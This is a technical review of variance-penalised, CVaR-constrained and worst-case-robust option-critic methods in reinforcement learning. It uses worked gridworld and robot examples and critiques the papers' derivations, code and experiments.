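In a hypothetical grid where every move succeeds, an agent can reach a goal worth 50 by a short route of four moves or a safe route of six. The third move on the short route enters a frozen cell, where the reward is random with mean 0 and variance 225. All other rewards are 0. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 50 × 0.99³, or about 48.5, and the safe route 50 × 0.99⁵, or about 47.5, so a risk-neutral agent takes the short route. Here ψ is 0.1, the weight Jain and colleagues chose for the four rooms in 2021.

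If every episode begins at the same place, the penalty is zero on both routes once the values have converged, because the danger comes after the first step. The agent therefore keeps taking the short route, whatever the value of ψ.

Now suppose some episodes begin in the cell beside the frozen one. From there, the agent can step onto the ice or go back two cells and take the safe route.

| Episode begins | Value of going over the ice | Value of avoiding it | Penalty for the first step towards the ice |
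|---|---|---|---|
| At the usual start | 48.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Beside the frozen cell | 49.5 | 46.6 | 22.5 |

In the second row, stepping onto the ice scores only 49.5 − 22.5 = 27, so the agent learns to turn back. An option uses the same policy in a cell whether it began there or passed through, so an agent that comes from further away also turns back and no longer reaches the goal by the short route. Entering that route from the usual start and returning takes ten moves in all, which is worth about 45.7. The agent therefore takes the safe route from the beginning because its expected return is higher, without any penalty at the start.

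This only works if enough episodes begin beside the ice. When the agent reaches that cell from elsewhere, there is no penalty, and learning favours the ice by 49.5 − 46.6 = 2.9. For the penalty of 22.5 to outweigh this advantage on average, at least one visit in eight must start an episode. The effect then reinforces itself, because an agent that avoids the short route rarely passes through the cell, so episode starts make up a larger share of its visits.

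The penalty also depends on the unit of reward. If the designer divides all rewards by ten, the advantage of crossing the ice drops to 0.29, but the penalty drops to 0.225, because the variance shrinks by a factor of 100. With the same ψ, the agent now crosses the ice. Gehring and Precup's measure avoids this problem because an absolute error is in the same unit as the reward.

With a fixed start, the penalty gives no protection once the values have settled, but with a constant step size they never settle completely. Each crossing of the ice shifts the estimated value of the cell before it, and over later episodes these shifts travel back to the start. Jain and colleagues appeal to this effect when they argue that the squared error at the first step captures variation in the whole return. The critic's step size determines how much of that variation reaches the start. If the agent keeps using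 one option on the short route, a step size of 0.5 gives an average squared error of about 21 at the start. The resulting penalty of 2.1 outweighs the short route's advantage of about 1. At a step size of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.16. In the four rooms, Jain and colleagues used 0.5 for the safe agent and 0.1 for the ordinary one. An agent whose step size shrinks over time, as standard proofs of convergence require, would lose this protection.

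### Where the algorithm departs from the derivation

The derivation averages over next states, so with exact values the penalty covers only random rewards. The agent cannot calculate that average without a model of its environment, so the algorithm uses the state the agent actually reaches. This matters when the danger lies in where an action leads. Suppose a step along a ledge leads to a cell worth 50 with 95 per cent probability and to the bottom, worth 0, with 5 per cent probability, with no reward either way. The derivation gives a penalty of zero. In the algorithm, the average squared error is about 116, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the ledge. Jain and colleagues say that the variance of the TD error reflects random transitions as well as random rewards, which is true of their algorithm but not of the formula they differentiate.

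The algorithm is the more useful of the two here, but the proof that the termination gradient is unchanged no longer applies to it. For example, an action might lead with equal probability to one of two states. A new option would be worth 10 in either state, while the current option is worth 10 in one and 0 in the other. The value of the next state then has a variance of 25 if the current option never stops, and zero if it always stops. Stopping therefore affects the variance of the sampled TD error, and an exact gradient would include a term for this effect. The algorithm leaves out that term and a similar one for the intra-option policies.

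A second discrepancy between the derivation and the pseudocode is how often the agent applies the penalty. The derivation includes it once per episode, but the pseudocode puts it inside the loop that runs at every step, and nothing turns it off after the first. The 2018 pseudocode has the same structure but no line for storing the squared error, so a programmer has to guess whether to keep the original value or recalculate it. The ordinary part of the update rightly runs at every step, because each step has a new action to judge, but the penalty pushes against the same first action each time.

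The total effect therefore appears to grow roughly in proportion to episode length. With ψ = 0.1, the effective weight is about 0.6 for a six-step episode and about 50 for one that reaches the 500-step limit of the four-room experiments. If two first actions are equally noisy, the one that leads to a longer episode receives the larger penalty.

This repetition may help the method work. In the corridor, one visit in eight had to be the beginning of an episode. If the goal were 20 steps further away, the agent would apply the penalty more than 20 times per episode, and fewer than one visit in a hundred would have to be the beginning of an episode. The four rooms have many possible starting cells, so few episodes begin beside any particular patch of ice. An implementation that followed the derivation exactly might show a weaker effect than the published one, in which the agent learns to avoid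 the frozen cells.

Early in training, the penalty on better-than-expected outcomes can be large. For example, an agent might start next to the goal, with all values at zero and four equally likely moves. When it first steps into the goal, the TD error is 50, its square is 2,500, and the penalty is 250. With a critic step size of 0.5, the move's estimated value rises to 25, which is 18.75 above the average of the four. The penalty outweighs this advantage, so the update makes the successful move much less likely. If the other moves stay at zero and all four remain equally likely, the update first favours the move at the third success. With a step size of 0.1, this happens only at the twelfth. A high critic step size therefore helps the safe agent for a reason unrelated to risk.

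### What the Atari code does

For Atari games, Jain and colleagues added the penalty to A2OC, the deep-network version of option-critic. In the paper, the penalty still covers only the first state and option, but the released program, *OC_theano.py*, appears to work differently. It updates the network after a batch of consecutive steps, which ends when the option stops, the episode ends or the batch reaches a maximum length. That maximum is 30 steps by default in the original A2OC training script, *train.py*.

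The program has a variable for where in the batch the penalty should begin, but it builds the formula once, before play starts, when that variable is zero. Later changes to the variable have no effect, so the penalty covers every step of every batch, using each step's own action and squared error. A disabled line of code would have done nearly the same thing explicitly. The program averages both the penalty and the ordinary term over the batch, so the penalty's relative weight does not grow with the length of the episode.

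This changes what the Atari experiments test. In the corridor, a penalty at every step would protect even an agent with a fixed start, because each arrival beside the ice would count towards the penalty. The Atari scores may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of a penalty on the first step alone.

As written, the code also lets the penalty change the critic. The program maximises a sum that includes −ψ log π(a) δ². This term is positive because the logarithm of a probability is negative, so the program can increase it by making the value estimates less accurate. The ordinary critic loss counteracts this with a default weight of 0.5, but the penalty outweighs it when ψ times the size of the logarithm exceeds 0.5. For ψ = 0.1 this happens only for actions with a probability below 0.7 per cent, but for ψ = 0.25 it happens for all actions with a probability below 13.5 per cent. If the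 published runs used this code, a low score at a high ψ could come from inaccurate value estimates as well as from too much caution.

The program also clips every reward to between −1 and 1 before learning from it. Gains of 10 and 200 points both count as 1, so the penalty does not reflect the difference between them.

### Limits and proposed remedies

Like option-critic, the method assumes that every option can start in every state. Jain and colleagues suggest restricting the states where each option can start. In the corridor, a designer could then prevent an option that crosses the ice from starting next to the ice, regardless of the option's expected return. In the Atari version, they also cut off the multi-step TD error when an option ends, and they would like to extend it into the next option.

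Safe Option-Critic keeps the penalty weight ψ fixed throughout training, but proposes starting it small and raising it gradually so that the agent can explore freely at first. For tasks where safety is not critical, Gehring and Precup instead proposed lowering the weight over time, so that the agent is cautious while it knows little and later moves towards the best policy. Raising ψ fits badly with the aim, stated in both versions of Safe Option-Critic, of reducing visits to undesirable states during learning. The agent would have the least protection when it is most likely to make mistakes. Lowering ψ also has a drawback, because the penalty on early successes would be at its strongest.

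Another proposal is to train options with different values of ψ and let the agent choose how much caution each part of the environment needs. In the 2018 version, Jain and colleagues assign this choice to the policy over options. That policy currently selects options by expected return alone, so it would also need a measure of risk. Without one, it would tend to pick the less cautious option.

The main limit is that the penalty covers only the first state and option. Jain and colleagues note that its influence can spread further, for example through random starting states or a neural network that treats similar states alike. They propose extending controllability to every state and option the agent passes through, which they expect to reduce risk further and speed up learning.

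The benefit of penalising unpredictable steps would depend on how the penalty is applied. If a one-way door closes behind the agent after its first move on the short route, the agent has no other move to choose when it reaches the ice, so a penalty on that step alone changes nothing. To discourage the first move, the agent has to count the risk that comes later. Gehring and Precup had already tried a version of this in a small maze where several positions looked identical. They added the discounted controllability of the next state and action to that of the current one, so that an unpredictable step could affect the decisions that led to it.

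## What changes when the variance of the whole return is penalised?

Penalising the variance of the whole return, instead of the squared TD error at one step, lets an agent take account of dangers further along its route. To do this, the agent must estimate that variance while it is still learning. Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues (2018) showed in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods* that it can do so with the same kind of step-by-step update that it uses for values.

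### A recursive equation for variance

Let G be the return from state s and G′ the return from the next state s′, so that G = r + γG′. Subtracting V(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γV(s′) on the right, gives

$$G - V(s) = \delta + \gamma\,\big(G' - V(s')\big)$$

The difference between the return and its expected value is the TD error at this step plus the discounted difference from the next state onwards. Squaring the right-hand side produces δ², γ²(G′ − V(s′))² and a cross term, 2γδ(G′ − V(s′)). The cross term averages to zero, because returns from s′ average V(s′) however the agent got there. If σ(s) stands for the variance of the return from s, what remains is

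$$\sigma(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2 + \gamma^2\,\sigma(s')\big]$$

This has the same form as the equation for values, with δ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of γ. A second critic can therefore learn σ in the usual way, with its own step size α_σ:

$$\sigma(s) \leftarrow \sigma(s) + \alpha_\sigma\big[\delta^2 + \gamma^2\sigma(s') - \sigma(s)\big]$$

*Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) generalises this by replacing γ² with γ²λ², where λ lies between 0 and 1. The estimate covers the whole return when λ = 1, and reduces to δ², the quantity Safe Option-Critic penalises, when λ = 0.

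### The corridor again

In the corridor example, the third of the four moves on the short route enters a frozen cell whose reward has a variance of 225. Every other TD error is zero once the values have converged, so the variance of the return is 225 just before the third move, 0.99² × 225 = 220.5 before the second, and about 216 at the start.

With ψ = 0.1, the penalty at the start is 21.6, which lowers the short route's score from 48.5 to 26.9. The safe route still scores 47.5, so the agent takes it from the first move, even if no episode ever begins beside the ice. The penalty also works when a one-way door closes behind the agent after that move, because the agent accounts for the risk before going through.

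The short route gains only about 1, so any ψ above 0.0045 is enough here. The right weight still depends on the unit of reward, and dividing all rewards by ten raises the threshold to 0.045. The new penalty also has the general faults of variance, such as counting unexpectedly high returns as risk.

### Direct and indirect estimates

Older methods estimate the variance indirectly, by estimating the second moment M(s), the average of G², and subtracting V(s)². A small error in V can cause a large error in this estimate when the return is large compared with its spread. At the start of the short route, M is about 2,570 and V² about 2,354. If the agent overestimates V by 1 and has M right, the indirect estimate drops from 216 to 118. The same error changes the direct estimate only from 216 to 217.

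Sherstan and colleagues compared the two methods on a chain of four states with random rewards, averaging 30 runs. When the value critic learned ten times faster than the second estimator, the indirect estimate fell well below zero, which is impossible for a variance, while the direct estimate rose smoothly to the correct value. In a random walk where the agent had to generalise between states, the direct method was far more accurate over 100 runs.

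One advantage of the indirect method was that its average variance estimate was closer to the truth when the experimenters fixed the value estimates at wrong numbers, although its individual estimates scattered much more. The direct method tended to overestimate the variance, because errors in the value estimates add to δ². An agent that uses the direct method may therefore avoid some states merely because its value estimates for them are inaccurate.

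### Adding the estimate to option-critic

Jain and Precup (2019), in *Learning Options using Constrained Return Variance*, applied the direct method to options. Their agent learns two critics for each combination of state, option and action, one for the value Q_U and one for the variance σ. It maximises the expected return minus ψσ for the first state and option. This resembles the objective of Safe Option-Critic, but σ now depends on everything that happens later in the episode, so all three learning rules change:

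| What the agent adjusts | Quantity in ordinary option-critic | Quantity with the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Actions within an option | Q_U(s, ω, a) | Q_U(s, ω, a) − ψσ(s, ω, a) |
| When an option stops | Q_Ω(s′, ω) − V_Ω(s′) | Q_Ω(s′, ω) − V_Ω(s′) − ψ[σ(s′, ω) − σ(s′)] |
| Choice of the next option | Q_Ω(s, ω) | Q_Ω(s, ω) − ψσ(s, ω) |

In the second row, σ(s′) is the average variance over the options that the agent might choose next. Suppose the agent is at the edge of the ice, where one option would cross and another would turn back, and it would pick either with equal probability if it chose again. Crossing has a value of 49.5 and turning back 46.6, so continuing to cross has an advantage of about 1.5 over choosing again, and ordinary option-critic makes the crossing option less likely to stop. But the crossing option has a variance of 225, compared with an average of 112.5. With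 ψ = 0.1, the penalty on this difference subtracts 11.25 from the advantage. The total becomes −9.8, so the crossing option becomes more likely to stop.

The third row gives the policy over options an incentive, absent in Safe Option-Critic, to choose a steady option over an erratic one of equal value. The formulas allow a different ψ for each state and option, but the experiments use a single value throughout.

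### What the estimate and the gradients leave out

The pseudocode does not quite compute the variance of the return. When an option may stop, the pseudocode passes back the highest value and the lowest variance among the available options, which can come from different options. Beside the ice, the value of 49.5 comes from the option that crosses, and the variance of 0 comes from the one that turns back. If options always stop there, the short route appears from the start to be more valuable and free of risk, so the agent enters it, as it did under the old penalty.

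The pseudocode also averages over stopping and continuing when it calculates the TD error, so its variance estimate leaves out the randomness in the agent's own decisions. Suppose continuing with an option always returns 0, switching to another always returns 10, and the agent switches half of the time. Ignoring discounting, the return has a variance of 25, but the estimated variance is 0.

Another gap is in the derivation of the gradients, which assumes that the agent's later choices do not affect the average squared TD error. This is untrue when chance decides where an action leads. For example, an action might lead with equal probability to one of two states. The first always gives a return of 50, and in the second the agent can choose a guaranteed 50 or 60. Choosing 60 raises the expected return from 50 to 55 and the variance from 0 to 25. With ψ = 0.3, choosing 50 therefore scores higher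 on the objective. The learning rule still leads the agent to choose 60, because neither choice has any variance after it. The agent thus learns to avoid future risks, but not to even out differences caused by earlier luck.

### Tests with options

Jain and Precup tested the method with four options in the four rooms. One hallway contained a frozen patch, where the reward had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8. The reward for reaching the goal was 50. Over 50 runs with ψ = 0.1, returns varied less than with ordinary option-critic, and the sample route avoided the patch. They also measured the variance of the return from every starting cell, using 100 episodes per cell and 25 trained agents, and found it lower with the penalty. They present these results as graphs and don't state the size of the reduction.

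*Safe Policy Learning with Constrained Return Variance* (Jain, 2019) reports a similar experiment with 100 runs, in which the agent visited the frozen hallway less often. The paper adds that, with longer training, a risk-neutral agent would match or exceed the cautious agent's average return.

A third paper, *Safe Hierarchical Policy Optimization using Constrained Return Variance in Options*, by Jain and Precup (2019), used ψ = 0.5 in the four rooms, again with 50 runs. Its variance critic had a step size of 0.002, compared with 0.05 in the workshop paper, so an estimate needs about 350 visits to move halfway to a fixed target instead of about 14. The larger ψ may partly make up for this delay.

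Jain and Precup also tried the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed figures learn to move. Over ten runs per task, the penalty reduced the differences between runs in Half Cheetah and Humanoid Standup, and the third paper reports the same for Ant, a four-legged figure. This is only weak evidence that the method reduces the variance of the return, because the method penalises differences between episodes under one policy, whereas these results show differences between separately trained agents. Each agent's return could vary little from episode to episode even if the agents scored very differently from one another.

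### The version without options

*Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain, Patil and colleagues, 2021) returns to an ordinary actor-critic without options. The agent samples its next action and uses it to update both the value critic and the variance critic, so the two estimates are always for the same action. The variance estimate therefore includes the randomness in the agent's choices. The derivation still leaves out how later choices affect the squared TD error, so the proof of convergence to a locally optimal policy does not hold in general for the true variance.

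To track the variance of the return during training, they ran 800 episodes with each policy at points along the learning curve. Over 100 runs in the four rooms with a frozen patch, the agent had about the same average return as the ordinary actor-critic and a much lower variance. Very high weights on the variance penalty hampered exploration and lowered the return. The chosen weight was ψ = 0.015. *Safe Actor-Critic* (Jain, Jain and Precup, 2018), an earlier version of the flat method, used 0.25 in a similar grid. The weights chosen in these papers range from 0.015 to 0.5 for almost the same problem, so they would give little guidance to a designer with a new task.

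The drop in average return is clearest in MuJoCo, where Jain, Patil and colleagues added the penalty to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used learning method. They ran 100 episodes with each trained policy and averaged the results over several training runs. The last two columns of the table below give estimates of the average return in the worst 5 per cent of episodes, assuming returns are normally distributed.

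| Task | Mean, PPO | Mean, with penalty | Variance, PPO | Variance, with penalty | Worst 5%, PPO | Worst 5%, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1,557 | 1,373 | 160,000 | 10,000 | 733 | 1,167 |
| Hopper | 1,944 | 1,624 | 660,000 | 400,000 | 271 | 321 |
| Walker2d | 3,058 | 2,625 | 1,210,000 | 920,000 | 792 | 649 |

The penalty reduces return by 12 per cent in Half Cheetah, 16 in Hopper and 14 in Walker2d, though the paper calls this loss slight. In Half Cheetah, the agent does much better in its bad episodes. In Hopper the improvement is small, and in Walker2d the estimate for the worst episodes is lower than without the penalty. These estimates rely on a normal distribution, which is only a rough guide for tasks in which a figure can fall over, but Walker2d illustrates how an agent can become more consistent and still do worse in its bad episodes.

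An older method based on the second moment kept nearly all of PPO's average return. It halved the variance in Half Cheetah but barely changed it in Hopper and slightly raised it in Walker2d.

Panda and colleagues removed the variance critic in 2026. One of their methods tracks how far each value estimate has moved around its running average during training. The other keeps ten copies of the value table, each trained on a random half of the experience, and measures how much their values differ. In a 12-by-12 grid with a frozen area in the middle, a simple agent using the first method had a similar average return to one trained without a penalty, but its return variance was about 500 rather than 3,000. Over ten seeds, both methods kept actor-critic agents out of the frozen area almost completely, while agents trained with the 2021 method avoided it only partly.

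However, unstable value estimates differ from variable returns. Two cells with equally random rewards can receive different penalties if the agent has visited one more often. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay within fixed limits, so it would hold even for a penalty unrelated to the variance of the return.

### Little work on options since 2019

Nobody appears to have published a variance-penalised method for learning options in 2025 or 2026. Distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the whole range of possible returns, could in principle distinguish an option that carries a small risk of disaster from one whose returns vary harmlessly. But no recent work seems to use it to make options safer.

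*QUOTA* (2018), an early combination of the two ideas, was designed to improve exploration. Each of its options chooses actions by one quantile of the estimated return, so a low quantile gives pessimistic choices and a high one optimistic choices. A higher-level policy learns which quantile to use, but nothing in the design makes the agent prefer the pessimistic options when a mistake would be harmful.

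The closest recent work, *Dynamic Option Creation in Option-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses variance to decide how many options an agent needs. Melchiades, Ramos and da Silva let the agent create a new option when the variance of an option's returns fails to fall during training, which they interpret as a sign that the existing options do not cover part of the environment. Over 30 runs in the four rooms, their best setting reached a target return in about 9 per cent fewer episodes than an agent with four fixed options. They acknowledge that some variance comes from the environment and is outside the agent's control. In a hallway with random rewards, the variance would stay high however well the agent had learned, so the agent might keep adding options for crossing the ice.

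## Can options be trained to cope with a wrong model of the world?

A variance penalty can only reflect randomness that the agent encounters during training. An agent may get the same return in every episode of a simulator and still fail on a real robot because the simulator had the wrong mass or friction. In *Learning Robust Options*, Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018) give the example of a robot arm that learns to lift a box. Factories replace such arms from time to time, and the learned behaviour may no longer work if the new arm is slightly longer.

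Suppose that a hopping robot has to get past a block of ice. The designer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the floor is normal and a 10 per cent chance that it is slippery. The robot has three options:

| Option | Return on a normal floor | Return on a slippery floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap over the block | 100 | −100 | 80 |
| Slide across it | 70 | 20 | 65 |
| Stop in front of it | 30 | 30 | 30 |

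In a simulator with only the normal floor, the robot learns to leap, and a variance penalty doesn't change this because every leap earns the same return of 100. Training on both floors doesn't help if the robot maximises its average return, since leaping still has the highest average. To prevent the leap, the designer has to give the slippery floor more weight in training than its probability would give it.

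### Training against the worst model

Mankowitz and colleagues apply the robust objective described earlier to options. In this example it favours stopping. The agent values each state as if the least favourable model in the designer's uncertainty set 𝒫 were true:

$$V^\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

For example, a step may lead to a cell worth 50, or to one worth 0 if the agent slips. If the chance of slipping is 1, 5 or 20 per cent under three models, the step is worth about 44.6, 42.8 or 36 with γ = 0.9. The agent uses the lowest value, 36, so it prefers a detour worth 40.

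Their algorithm, robust options policy iteration (ROPI), repeats two stages. First, the agent generates episodes with a "nominal" model, which is the designer's standard version of the robot, and uses them to train the critic with a worst-case TD error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s)$$

The agent then adjusts the options' policies to raise the worst-case value. To find this value, it has to calculate the next state from the current one under every model in the set. This is easy in a simulator with known equations, but a real robot observes only one next state.

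Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the gradient of the worst-case return shrinks to zero, so learning approaches a point, possibly only a local optimum, where small changes bring no further improvement. The proof requires shrinking step sizes and a critic that can represent the best value function, conditions that a deep network may not meet. It also weights states by how often the agent would visit them under the worst-case models, while the algorithm collects its episodes under the nominal model. If the robot rarely slips under the nominal model, the agent gets little practice in the states that follow a slip.

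### Longer poles and heavier arms

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns a point for each step that the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical, up to 200 points. Mankowitz and colleagues drew five pole lengths between 0.5 and 5 metres for the uncertainty set and used 0.5 metres for the nominal model. They tested the trained agents on lengths across the same range, with 100 episodes per length.

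Their first experiment used very simple options. A learned boundary divided the states into two regions, and the agent always pushed left in one and right in the other. To their surprise, this agent balanced poles of all lengths in the test, even though it had trained only on the 0.5-metre pole and without the worst-case update. They attribute this to the coarse boundary, because the slightly different state produced by a longer pole is usually on the same side of it, where the correct push is the same. A longer pole also tips over more slowly, which may have made the task easier. The ordinary options already worked well, so the worst-case update could add little.

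The second experiment used a deep Q-network (DQN) that had to learn CartPole and Acrobot together. In Acrobot, a motor at the elbow of a two-link arm swings the arm up to a target height, and the agent loses 1 point per step for up to 500 steps. The uncertainty set contained five masses for the upper link between 1 and 5 kilograms, and the nominal mass was 1 kilogram. An ordinary DQN kept switching between partial solutions to the two tasks. The network learned both when it had a separate final layer for each task, which Mankowitz and colleagues treat as an option. However, its scores fell as the poles grew longer and the arms heavier, most severely in CartPole. With the worst-case update, it solved both tasks across the whole range. Mankowitz and colleagues plot the scores as curves but don't give figures for the size of the gain.

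The options in this network are hierarchical only in a limited sense, because the task determines which option runs, and that option runs for the whole episode. The experiment therefore shows that a single behaviour can learn to handle a longer pole. It provides little evidence about agents that switch between options, where one option may leave the robot in a state that the next cannot handle. The tests also barely went outside the uncertainty set, since the heaviest arms exceeded its range by only half a kilogram and none of the poles exceeded it.

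The agent looks for the least favourable pole separately at every step, so it prepares for a pole that changes length as it swings. According to *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), preparing for a changing model gives the same solution as preparing for a fixed one if the uncertainty set is "rectangular", meaning it allows any combination of models across states. A set of five poles is not rectangular, because a pole's length affects its motion in every state. The agent may therefore be more cautious than a pole of fixed length requires.

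### Limiting the average of the worst cases

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, object that worst-case training ignores how likely the worst model is. The hopping robot would stop in front of the ice even if only one floor in a million were slippery. Their method, OC3, instead uses a probability distribution over models. It minimises the average loss C, where the loss is the negative of the return, and limits the CVaR of the loss, its average in the worst fraction ε of cases:

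$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le \zeta$$

With ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0, the average return in the worst tenth of episodes must be at least 0. Leaping breaks this limit because its average there is −100. Sliding and stopping both meet it, and sliding has the higher average return overall. A robot that leaps one time in six and slides the rest of the time also meets the limit, with a worst-tenth average of exactly 0. It sometimes falls, but its overall average return is 67.5, compared with 65 for always sliding.

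To enforce the limit during training, Hiraoka and colleagues add a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

$$L = \mathbb{E}[C] + \lambda\left(v + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-v)\big] - \zeta\right)$$

Here v is a loss threshold, and only the part of an episode's loss above v adds to the penalty. The algorithm adjusts v until a fraction ε of episodes have losses above it. It raises λ when the estimated CVaR is above ζ and lowers λ when the estimate is below ζ.

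The penalty depends on the loss over a whole episode, but option-critic learns from individual steps. Hiraoka and colleagues therefore adopt a technique that Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) used for agents without options. They add to the state a variable x that tracks how much more the agent can lose before it reaches the threshold v. If x ends below zero, the agent receives a penalty of λ/ε times the overshoot. For example, suppose v = 100, λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, with no discounting. Losses of 60, 30 and 40 take x from 100 to 40, then 10, then −30. The penalty is 0.5 × 30 / 0.1 = 150, so the total loss of 130 counts as 280. An episode with a loss of 90 has no penalty.

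Option-critic can now use its usual kinds of update to minimise the average loss in the altered problem. The penalty affects which actions an option takes, when it stops and which option comes next, whereas in Safe Option-Critic it directly affects only the actions. Because x is part of the state, an option can also behave more cautiously after high early losses.

The derivation assumes that the environment draws its parameters independently in each state. One reviewer, in the reviews NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, asked why this should hold, since the environment could equally well draw them once and keep them. The difference can be large. Suppose friction has a 10 per cent chance of being low, and each low-friction step incurs a penalty of 10. With one draw for a ten-step episode, the worst tenth of episodes have a penalty of 100 each. With a new draw at every step, the average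 penalty per episode is still 10, but the worst tenth average only about 28, because few episodes contain many low-friction steps. Independent draws therefore make a CVaR limit easier to satisfy, although in worst-case training a separate choice at each step makes the agent more cautious. The environments in the experiments instead set their parameters at random at the start, which suits a real robot better than the assumption does.

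### How well OC3 kept to its limits

Hiraoka and colleagues tested OC3 on three simulated robots. In one version of each task, the parameters varied continuously. The half-cheetah's torso mass, for example, had a mean of 7 and ranged from 1 to 13. In the other version, each parameter had a common value and a rare one. For the hopper, which faced a block of ice, ground friction was 2.0 in 90 per cent of cases and 0.1 in the rest.

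They compared OC3 with methods that optimised options for the average case, the worst model or the worst tenth of episodes. For each task, they set ζ to the best CVaR that any of these methods had achieved. Expressed as returns, the limits and results were:

| Task | Parameters | Minimum average return in the worst tenth | Runs that met it, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Continuous | 106.1 | 36 |
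| Walker | Continuous | 1,169.9 | 35 |
| Hopper with ice block | Continuous | 441.3 | 35 |
| Half-cheetah | Two values | −214.9 | 36 |
| Walker | Two values | 905.1 | 35 |
| Hopper with ice block | Two values | 331.7 | 36 |

OC3 met the limit in 213 of 216 runs, and its average return was higher than those of the two methods that train only for bad cases. Hiraoka and colleagues give the average returns only in charts and do not discuss how much lower OC3's average return is than that of the method that optimises the average case. That comparison matters most to a designer who wants to know how much return is lost by meeting the limit. The negative limit for the half-cheetah also shows that a limit based on other methods' results may be too lenient for practical use.

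The hopper trained for the average case ran with its torso bent far forward, which helped it jump over the block on a normal floor but made it slip and fall on a slippery one. The hopper trained with OC3 kept its torso upright. On a normal floor it landed on the block and slid across. On a slippery floor, which was the rare case, it stopped in front of the block, so it did not complete the task but avoided a fall.

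The reviewers agreed that OC3 was a small advance over Chow and Ghavamzadeh's method. One found the two algorithms almost identical, except that OC3 updates several sets of parameters instead of one. Another asked why ordinary option-critic could not solve the altered problem, and why the half-cheetah and the walker needed options at all. In the published paper, Hiraoka and colleagues answer that the earlier method does not handle uncertain model parameters, and that their gradient rules for options under such uncertainty are new. One reviewer adjusted the score after their clarification, while another kept a "weak accept". The NeurIPS meta-reviewer noted the doubts about novelty but called the work valuable and technically strong.

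All the methods in the main comparison use options, so the results show what the CVaR limit adds, but not whether a hierarchical agent handles a wrong model better than a flat one.

### Taking risks only when necessary

An earlier method also adds a running total to the state, but uses it to decide when a risk is worth taking. In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016) have the agent maximise the probability that its total reward reaches a threshold. At the end of an episode, the agent receives 1 if it has reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 90, the hopping robot would leap, because no other option can earn that much. With a threshold of 25, it would stop, because stopping always earns enough to reach the threshold.

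They tested the method, SARiCoS, in simulated football. A striker had 150 steps to score against a goalkeeper and could use three skills: moving to the ball, dribbling and shooting. The agent learned which skill to use and how hard to kick while dribbling. When its team was losing 0–1, it dribbled fast and scored about 74 goals per 100 episodes, while the goalkeeper captured the ball 21 times. When its team was winning 1–0, it dribbled slowly, then stood on the ball until time ran out. It scored about one goal per 100 episodes, and the goalkeeper captured the ball about seven times. These are averages over three training runs.

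A striker that maximised expected return scored fewer than two goals per 100 episodes when losing, because it settled for the small rewards for dribbling and moving to the ball. SARiCoS helped with badly designed rewards, but the experiment did not vary the physics. The threshold is a poor measure of safety on its own, because the agent treats a narrow miss the same as a disaster. A robot that cannot reach the threshold by safe means would accept a high risk of breaking itself.

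In *Identifying Reusable Early-Life Options*, Weber, Martin and colleagues choose short options for a robot that has not yet learned anything and might otherwise damage itself with random movements. They score each option by its average return minus a penalty for the probability of a very poor result. To find the options, they train good policies for a few sample tasks, copy short stretches of them as candidates, try each candidate in many situations and keep the best. Simulated robots that chose among these options at random performed about as well as robots that had trained for hundreds of thousands of steps. The tasks differed in the energy cost of movement, not in mass or friction, but a designer could apply the same selection to a range of physical models.

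### Recent work on robust skills

Recent papers on options and skills often use "robust" to mean something looser than protection against the worst model. In *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025), a simulated robot first learns a set of walking skills, and a higher-level policy then learns to choose among them. One test involved walking over ground with random friction. The method outperformed other skill-discovery methods on most tasks, but because the skills stay fixed in the second stage, the robot can adapt to the ground only by choosing among them, and at least one must already work there. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) reports that a real robot crawled under an obstacle on both wood and a rubber mat. This is encouraging, but testing on two surfaces shows little about where the skill would fail.

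Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, study how fast an agent recovers after its environment changes. Their agent receives a penalty for ending an option, like the deliberation cost described earlier, but the penalty depends on how much better the option is than the best alternative. Once another option is at least as good, the penalty's target value is zero and the agent can switch freely. They tested the agent in Pinball, where it has to reach a goal among obstacles, and moved the goal after 250 episodes. Across ten seeds, the agent succeeded in 52 per cent of the first ten episodes after the move, compared with 18 per cent for an agent with a fixed penalty. Nearly half of the attempts still failed, and a physical robot might not survive such failures.

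Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, prove how much an agent can lose when it reuses old policies in an environment with different dynamics. They describe each environment as a weighted mixture of known building blocks. If the weights are q in the old environment and p in the new one, the bound on the loss contains the term

$$\kappa = \min\big(2,\; L\,\lVert p - q \rVert\big)$$

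where L is a constant. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the environments grow apart, whereas a worst-case guarantee ends at the edge of the uncertainty set. In a gridworld with new combinations of rewards and dynamics, the agent reached a policy accuracy of 93.6 per cent, against 86.7 for a method that assumes fixed dynamics. However, it needs to know the weights of the new environment, which must itself be a mixture of the same building blocks. The policies are also not options in the strict sense, because the agent can switch between them at every step.

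### What the designer must know, and what happens outside the range

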